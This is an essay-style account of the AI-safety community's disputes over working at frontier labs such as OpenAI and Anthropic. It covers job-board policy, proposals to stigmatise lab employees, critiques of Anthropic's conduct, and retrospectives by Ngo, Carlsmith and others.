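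Within months, 80,000 Hours gave up part of that position in OpenAI's case. On 3 July 2024, after the resignations and the dispute over non-disparagement agreements, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI no longer deserved free recruitment. Raemon thought some individuals might still do good there, but they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and a job board cannot select for either. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied the same day that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI and had already cut its listings to information security and direct safety work. He kept those because he thought that even a reckless company's models should be protected from theft, and that safety research there could be valuable even if management gave it low priority.

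Raemon then asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI created a worthless job and called it alignment. Raemon put a 60% chance on one job advertised at the time really being capabilities work. Barnes didn't expect the teams' descriptions of their work to be outright lies, but said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year. Raemon found this too trusting of a company that had broken its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team. The post called for much less than ostracism, and it scored +266, far above either "selling out" post.

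80,000 Hours called the question "complicated" in the revised career guide it published that August. It still said that a lab job could be the best option for some readers, but it advised against most roles, including sales, communications and work on larger models, unless the reader trusted the company enough to feel "awesome" about its success. It also advised anyone who joined a lab to keep friends outside the company and stay financially able to leave.

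In 2025, Joe Rogero, a researcher at MIRI, said he always answered no when software engineers asked him whether they should work at a frontier lab. He credited Anthropic and DeepMind with important safety research, but thought that most safety work at the labs either helped them keep scaling up their models or gave them an excuse to. He recommended policy work or outside research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. He called joining a lab to advance capabilities one of the gravest mistakes a person can make, which was a severe criticism of the choice but not a call to shun the person.

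### What can a careful person do inside a lab?

The most common defence of taking a lab job is that somebody else will take it otherwise. One commenter on Ellen's post thought the replacement would be less skilled and less worried about safety. The commenter also thought that members of an organisation gradually come to believe what they keep telling each other. They applied this argument to capabilities jobs too, because an engineer who raises concerns may be harder to dismiss than someone whose whole job is safety.

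80,000 Hours found this argument weak. Companies usually hire the candidate they expect to do the job best, so if the work is harmful, that person would do more harm than a replacement. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. Rogero added that the argument requires someone to be no better than the replacement at advancing AI but noticeably better at making it safe. That objection is much stronger for capabilities jobs than for jobs that really are about safety, where doing the work better is the goal. This is why the dispute over what labs call "safety" matters so much.

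Hopes of changing a lab's direction have fared worse. A commenter replying to Elmore said the reasons to join included steering the company at a critical time and persuading colleagues. Elmore had already argued in the post that one person joining a company of a thousand would absorb its views instead. Another commenter, Jason, suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. He suggested that people who join anyway should live well below their salary and announce in advance what would make them quit. 80,000 Hours disagreed with Elmore about whether anyone should join, but it also said that influencing a lab's culture shouldn't be a major reason to take a job there. Even OpenAI's board had failed to control the company, so a new employee's chances look poor.

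A whistleblower needs access more than influence. One reader of Ellen's post defended even a largely ceremonial safety job because the holder could leave a record of ignored warnings and eat lunch every day with capabilities researchers. Ellen asked why, then, nobody had blown the whistle yet. A defender of lab jobs replied that there was nothing to reveal, because everyone knew the labs were trying to build AGI and current models were not dangerous enough to kill everyone. Ellen thought that waiting for such a model would mean waiting too long. She wanted employees to expose current wrongdoing, such as the use of illegally copied training data.

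Rogero accepted that someone should be in a position to raise the alarm, but doubted that a new recruit would be that person. He argued that labs will probably restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, that a known whistleblower is unlikely to get a second chance, and that the danger may never become obvious enough to convince outsiders. The OpenAI resignations of 2024, a few months after Ellen's question, did produce public warnings, though the company's non-disparagement agreements discouraged them.

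Critics also held that lab work speeds up the race, even when the worker intends the opposite. Their main example was again reinforcement learning from human feedback. 80,000 Hours guessed that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. It also said that slower progress now might let computing power pile up and make later progress more abrupt. Ellen questioned that premise because the labs' own purchases were a major reason chipmakers were expanding production.

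The last objection was that employees and advisers improve a lab's reputation by working with it. A commenter on Ellen's post asked whether 80,000 Hours, known for helping people do good, lent some of its own reputation to each lab it listed. Barnes had told Raemon that a listing was not an endorsement, but promised to think about whether readers took it as one. Elmore worried more that effective altruists who worked at labs, hoped to, or had friends there would be reluctant to say how dangerous the work was. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this could happen, but thought that people seeking jobs in AI policy felt the pressure more, and that experience at a lab could give someone a better platform for warnings. Neither offered figures, and there are examples among OpenAI's former staff that support each view.

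### The case for stigma

Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 26 June 2025) urged people to state their real beliefs about the danger without embarrassment. Soares was writing about how to describe the risk. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who posts on LessWrong as geoffreymiller, replied that courage should extend to moral judgments of the people responsible.

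Miller wanted the community to call lab employees evil and to stigmatise, ostracise and punish them. He included those in safety roles, whose work he described as performative. He argued that if activists say an industry is risking everyone's children but won't condemn the people in it, the public will conclude that the activists don't mean it. He thought rationalists and effective altruists held back because lab employees were like them and often their friends or housemates. In his view, a decade of polite persuasion had failed. He would offer employees a way back after a period of intense shame, if they left, exposed what their employers were doing and joined the opposition.

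Miller's earlier entry in an essay competition run by Open Philanthropy, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, argued that making AI research a moral taboo could delay it more than government regulation would. Part of his reasoning, he wrote in a later discussion, was that critics can't take away AI developers' salaries or shares, but can take away the prestige of their jobs without waiting for elections or treaties. He expected a campaign by people who personally knew the developers to work better than a consumer boycott.

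Several people who rejected Miller's language accepted much of his moral judgment. Ben Pace of Lightcone wrote that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and morally responsible for it. He supported a stigma on working there, but he thought that someone could commit an atrocity without having an evil character, and he feared ostracising a person and then finding out he had been wrong. He asked Miller for a practical guide to holding a firm moral line with people in one's social circle without ruining every friendship. Another user, TsviBT, was willing to tell researchers that their work was evil, but not that they were, reasoning that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually.

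Drake Thomas, who worked on capabilities at Anthropic and was among those accused, replied that he believed his work reduced existential risk overall, but he put the chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25%. He thought capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. He saw most lab employees as ordinary people who told themselves a vague story about doing good, and he thought working at a lab took less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company. Miller objected that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion. Thomas answered that people can't use this calculation to judge the guilt of those who don't share its assumptions. When Pace pointed out that the law sometimes holds people liable for harm they didn't foresee, Thomas agreed that many lab employees could fairly be accused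 of negligence or wilful ignorance.

Miller and a critic also disagreed about whether stigma would work. Miller cited the campaigns against slavery and landmines, and said that formal law seldom succeeds without moral disapproval behind it. The critic replied that calling people evil works once most of the public already agrees, as with meat-eating in largely vegetarian parts of India, but otherwise damages the credibility a small movement needs. In one survey the critic cited, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. That indicates concern about the technology, but not contempt for its engineers. The critic also observed that campaigns against weapons and fossil fuels had targeted companies and leaders and had rarely tried to shame researchers, so there are few close historical tests of Miller's plan.

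Commenters in the thread discussed whether the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann had been evil. Boaz Barak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, called the comparison with lab employees abhorrent. He said the thread gave him no wish to talk to people who held such views. Earlier advocates of friendship had wanted to keep talking to people like him. Soares, whose post had started the discussion, considered the question of whether lab employees were evil a distraction and encouraged people to avoid it.

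In September 2025 Miller told the National Conservatism conference that AI developers were traitors to humanity. On LessWrong he argued for stigmatising everyone associated with building AGI or superintelligence. Habryka replied that he favoured stigma for people working on frontier development, but not for everyone loosely connected with AI, such as engineers building self-driving cars or people trying to stop dangerous AI. Miller said he largely agreed. Their agreement left it unclear whether the stigma should cover safety staff at the labs. Miller had condemned them outright in June, while Habryka had said in 2023 that he reacted differently to them than to other lab employees, as long as their work was really about safety.

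### Enemies and manners

Another LessWrong writer distinguished hostility from rudeness. The writer argued that the community had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while feeling uneasy about them, because it had never clearly decided that they were opponents. As evidence, the writer cited an old LessWrong discussion in which the top answer recommended jobs at OpenAI. The writer proposed being quicker to regard others as enemies while staying cordial, polite and professional with them. Under this approach, someone could have a civil conversation with a lab employee but would not help the lab recruit.

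*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the label is harmful even when used politely. If two groups come to believe they must destroy each other, they stop looking for deals that would benefit both, and conflict becomes more likely. The post's main example was a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that AI company leaders would discard him if they could. Some readers replied that one side may already see the other as an enemy, in which case the side that fails to notice loses. One said that no compromise was possible with people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity. Another, who thought capabilities researchers should stop, offered to talk kindly with any of them, and worried that people who are called evil may start to behave that way.

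An Anthropic employee, speaking only for themselves, explained on LessWrong why they took part less than they otherwise would. The main reason was lack of time, but hostility made commenting take longer. They said that technical discussions often turned into demands that Anthropic change its behaviour, with people treating the employee as a stand-in for the company. Some people were needlessly rude, and others searched for quotations that would sound as bad as possible. The employee thought social censure was legitimate if someone believed AI developers were doing harm, but wanted people to keep it separate from scientific discussion. They cited one frequent critic of Anthropic as an example of someone whose posts were hostile without being rude.

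A reply agreed that many of these changes would help, but put much of the responsibility on Anthropic's leaders. If they regularly answered their critics somewhere, such as a public comment section or a quarterly question session, others could send complaints there. Until then, critics would keep raising complaints with whichever employees joined a conversation. A researcher with no say over company policy thus ends up answering for it, and the employees most willing to talk get the most complaints.

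Some opponents protested outside AI companies, as Pace had done several times. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to halt frontier development if the other major labs did too. Only the companies' leaders could meet these demands, so the strikes targeted ordinary employees less than Miller's proposal did. Others were still joining the labs, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

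Miller insisted that stigma is not violence and that he was not calling for violence. In 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

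## How widespread is the antagonism, and how do insiders explain it?

A hunger strike or a popular forum comment shows that some people are hostile to the labs, but not how many. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study published on the website of the research nonprofit FAR AI, gives a rough idea. Between March 2023 and February 2024, it asked 17 AI safety experts a standard set of questions, including one about what big mistakes the community had made or was still making.

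Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three complained that the community was too cozy with them. Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Adam Gleave wanted more independent experts who were willing to criticise the companies. But Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention. Filan was unsure whether it worked better to influence companies from the inside or pressure them from outside.

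These numbers are minimums because the interviewer didn't cover every topic with everyone. The other twelve didn't necessarily approve of the labs. Still, more people brought up the community's reliance on abstract theory (nine) or its insularity (eight). The complaints about lab researchers were also fairly mild. Interviewees said that these researchers had a conflict of interest and that their contracts limited what they could say about their employers.

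The author chose interviewees partly at random and partly for seniority, ease of access, and a range of opinions and backgrounds. The author approached several MIRI staff, but nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample probably understates opposition to the labs. The interviews ended before the OpenAI resignations of May 2024. The study was done only once, so it can't show whether opinion was changing.

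### Anthropic's share of the talent

According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, the community's plan in 2024 included investing heavily in Anthropic. Under this plan, the company would do technical research, try out voluntary safety commitments, and give the community a say in decisions. The series' author had helped write an early proposal for such commitments, called responsible scaling policies, under which a company stops scaling up its models if tests show dangerous capabilities that it can't yet handle.

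*Have we already lost?* estimates that in 2024 Anthropic employed more of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation, and that by 2026 it employed more than half. The paper doesn't treat this as clearly bad, because if the best hope was for Anthropic to win the race and spend its lead on safety, talent would have to gather there. But the concentration would be bad if Anthropic was wrong about important questions, or if money and status were distorting its judgment. Either way, the author found it sad that the community no longer really had "an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

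One commenter called this an exaggeration, since there were plenty of other safety organisations. Another thought it was plausible for technical research but false for policy, forecasting and public opinion. A third said the 2024 plan had belonged to the people around Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, not to the whole field. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone guessed from his own spreadsheets that about 55% of the talent among effective altruists working on safety was at Anthropic. Someone else doubted it was a majority, especially if non-technical people were counted. The figure depends on who is judging the talent, so "more than half" is a rough estimate.

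Some of the old personal ties survived too. In January 2025 Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. When a reporter asked Amodei about effective altruism, she said she didn't identify with the term and that it seemed a bit outdated.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, mostly on how dangerous advanced AI might be. When he left in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he published a long discussion of the arguments against joining the company.

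He thought the technology that Anthropic and its rivals were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might well play an important part in this. He wrote that everyone who worked there should face this directly. He also thought that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of these companies try. MIRI would agree with most of this. But he didn't think it followed that Anthropic should shut down on its own, or that people worried about safety should refuse to work there.

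Carlsmith tentatively concluded that Anthropic did more good than harm, because a leading company can set an example in testing for danger and people may believe it when it publishes evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he didn't think the decision to work there depended on it. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much worse, and he thought they were right to be there because their own work did good. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's 2017 case for its partnership with OpenAI depended on the lab's importance and on shared values.

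Some critics say people should work to restrain AI companies from the outside. Carlsmith supported restraint, but argued that a pause mainly buys time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He also thought people inside a company could help by getting it to support regulation. He had no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent, and said he was mostly "biting the bullet".

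Under the terms he negotiated, Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit or to see Anthropic's shares lose value. He also published his disagreements with the company so that nobody would take his job as an endorsement of everything it did. He was substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

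Carlsmith wrote all this before he started at Anthropic, so it is good evidence of why a worried person joins a lab, but it can't show whether his precautions will work. He hoped the company would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do, and wished he were more confident that it would. One reader asked whether investors wouldn't simply replace Dario Amodei with someone who would maximise profits.

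### The case against Anthropic

Two long critiques from 2025 argued that Anthropic had not earned this kind of trust. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, accused its leaders of breaking the company's founding promise. According to Samin, Amodei had led early investors to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. One of those investors was Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said pushed the frontier.

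Samin quoted a LessWrong writer who had raised this with several Anthropic employees at a happy hour. Some said it had never been an explicit commitment, the group agreed that the misunderstanding was odd, and the conversation moved on. The writer later regretted letting it drop. This is a small example of agrippa's 2022 complaint that friendly company makes it hard to press a serious point.

Samin also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken a California AI safety bill that its staff wanted it to support, and of quietly deleting from its responsible scaling policy a commitment to plan for a pause. The best documented charge was that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked some departing employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic changed course in July 2024, after Habryka made the practice public. Neel Nanda, who had signed one of the agreements, confirmed that it explicitly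 forbade him to discuss its existence.

Remmelt Ellen, who had earlier criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising lab jobs, argued in a post that Anthropic's founders had already behaved as "moderate accelerationists" at OpenAI. Amodei had co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of Anthropic's founders had worked on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Ellen thought this work had sped up AI development and that no safety research by the same people could make up for it, but acknowledged that the post was not a balanced analysis.

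Neither critique called for shunning Anthropic's employees. Samin wanted them to question their leaders and to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. Ellen told people who had joined later that the post was probably not about their work, but asked them to consider whether they were comfortable following the company's leaders.

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that readers of Samin's post couldn't easily separate what Samin knew from what Samin had inferred. For instance, Samin had written that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI was, which could be wrong if the two companies divided their staff, computing power or executives' time very differently. Ngo would have preferred a few solid claims that Anthropic had broken a clear and desirable standard. Without them, he thought, the post mostly created "a miasma of distrust"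 between Anthropic and LessWrong. He admitted, though, that the community had historically tended to trust labs too much.

Another commenter replied that Samin had listed explicit statements that Anthropic made and then violated, so debating manners was beside the point. The reply is fair about the severance agreements but less so about the frontier promise, which depends on what several people understood Amodei to mean in private.

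An OpenAI employee was glad that Anthropic existed and thought many criticisms of both companies were naive. Someone answered that the real disagreement was probably about how likely AI was to kill everyone. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Carlsmith put the risk very high and took the job anyway.

### Ngo's account of what went wrong

By 2026, Ngo had become much more critical of the community's willingness to give labs the benefit of the doubt. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), the second in a series of retrospectives, he argued that alignment researchers had been among the main people advancing AI capabilities, and that others had been too afraid of powerful people to say so. He reread Adam Shimi's 2021 post on how to deal with OpenAI and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thought he had done so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified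 at how "sycophantic" he had been.

Much of the post recounts the history of individual projects. At OpenAI, alignment researchers helped build WebGPT, a language model that could look things up online, partly because they thought this would make it more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which one team member described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and started work on DeepMind's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper presented building a helpful assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

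Ngo thought that people had defended such work with arguments flexible enough to justify nearly anything. One argument, which Alexander had already doubted in 2023, was that fast progress now would slow later progress. Sam Altman had made this case to Ngo in person, saying that faster progress in algorithms would prevent a dangerous jump when more computing power arrived. Ngo stopped believing him only after learning that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add computing power.

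Ngo wanted people to ask for honest public conversations about what had happened, rather than a tribunal, and to consider how sincerely others took part when deciding whom to work for, fund or associate with. This would affect individual lab employees, but it is much milder than the stigma Geoffrey Miller had proposed. Capabilities researchers usually get more of the blame, but Ngo held alignment researchers to account because he thought they took their effect on the world unusually seriously, whereas he expected nearly all capabilities researchers to follow local incentives.

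His account of other people's motives calls for some caution. He set aside the usual LessWrong practice of accepting what people say about their own reasons, and he withdrew one claim about Amodei after readers sent him more evidence. His confession is stronger evidence because he was describing his own fear, and it reflected badly on him.

A commenter on the first post in the series suggested a simpler explanation: making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, especially when models were weak, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, the community might have had no better options. This could explain why so much safety work ended up helping capabilities, but not why Ngo downvoted a post that raised the problem.

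Wei Dai, who had criticised the bargain with Altman, thought Ngo was too easy on MIRI. MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team, and Wei Dai took this as a sign that people in general are bad at strategy. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand intelligence better.

Jan, a researcher in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, raised the most uncomfortable objection. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write down their thoughts. It published none of them and went back to theory. Jan wrote that the group got roughly no credit for this and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. People admire Daniel Kokotajlo for giving up so much when he left OpenAI, but Jan pointed out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo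 who never joined would have struggled to get noticed. Ngo also owed some of his audience to his years at DeepMind and OpenAI.

Ngo accepted much of this. He thought groups that did give credit for restraint would do better in the long run, even if they stayed small. But he conceded that Ben Hoffman, who had criticised OpenAI in 2017, had received little recognition from the wider community. Another commenter said he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but had no wish to, because he didn't want to die. Jan doubted that most people could keep this up, and thought they were more likely to convince themselves that the better-paid job was harmless.

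The thread was more civil than the 2025 argument about whether lab employees were evil. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, thanked Ngo for the post and disagreed with much of it, but listed points on which a more detailed argument could lead them to rethink their career.

### Bensinger against Alexander

The angriest exchange of 2026 was between two people who worried about AI and didn't work at any of the labs. In April, Rob Bensinger, who had long worked on communications at MIRI, wrote on X that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and staff for two of the leading AI companies, and accused them of managing their public image instead of saying plainly how worried they were. He directed much of this at Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people".

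Scott Alexander replied that the people in question had been quite open about the risk. Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". MIRI, he said, had itself introduced DeepMind to its funders, helped to interest Altman and Elon Musk in AI, and told ambitious investors that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. He wrote that MIRI and some PauseAI people were now sabotaging every strategy except their own. If they had got their way, he argued, there would be no Anthropic, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing with hardly any alignment research. He had made a similar argument in August 2022.

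Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought Bensinger and Alexander were both badly wrong about who believed what. He thought Bensinger had lumped Anthropic's leaders together with Open Philanthropy's AI researchers, who had studied the risk of AI takeover for years and rated it higher than Amodei did. He also thought Alexander had blamed MIRI for too much. In his view, if Amodei had trouble persuading people that AI was dangerous, it was mostly because the idea sounded implausible to them, and most of his audience had never heard of MIRI. Shlegeris added that MIRI put very little effort into attacking other safety advocates, and that those who did attack them sincerely thought the other strategies were bad.

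Bensinger apologised for sounding as though he was condemning everyone at Open Philanthropy, and explained that he had originally been answering a question about why he thought effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have reduced the risk from AI. Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

Habryka did not think the corrections settled the matter. He found Bensinger's description reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, for the heads of two major effective altruist organisations. Alexander's reply upset him so much that he considered giving up his work. Habryka predicted that about 75% of the effective altruists with an opinion would side with Alexander. Shlegeris disagreed, and expected many to change their minds once they read criticism of the reply. Both men know the community well and still disagreed,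 so any estimate of its opinion is uncertain.

### Shared facts and disputed blame

These accounts mostly agree on how the labs got started. Ngo, like Alexander, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander did not deny that effective altruists had supplied the labs with money and people. Ellen and Ngo say many of the same researchers scaled up OpenAI's language models. The writers disagree largely over who should have known better: MIRI, for exciting the wrong people about superintelligence, or Open Philanthropy and its circle, for backing the labs and then hesitating to criticise them.

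A few disagreements are about facts. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. The researcher Beth Barnes cautioned that the result probably exaggerates the benefit, because the small model was trained to please the same kind of raters who judged it.

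The larger factual dispute is about what would have happened without OpenAI. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, since Google's executives had declined to invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT frightened them. Alexander thinks a couple of extra years would have achieved little, because people would have been just as slow to recognize the danger. On Anthropic, both could be partly right. Amodei's work at OpenAI may have helped start a race that would otherwise have come later, and Anthropic may still make that race less dangerous than it would be otherwise.
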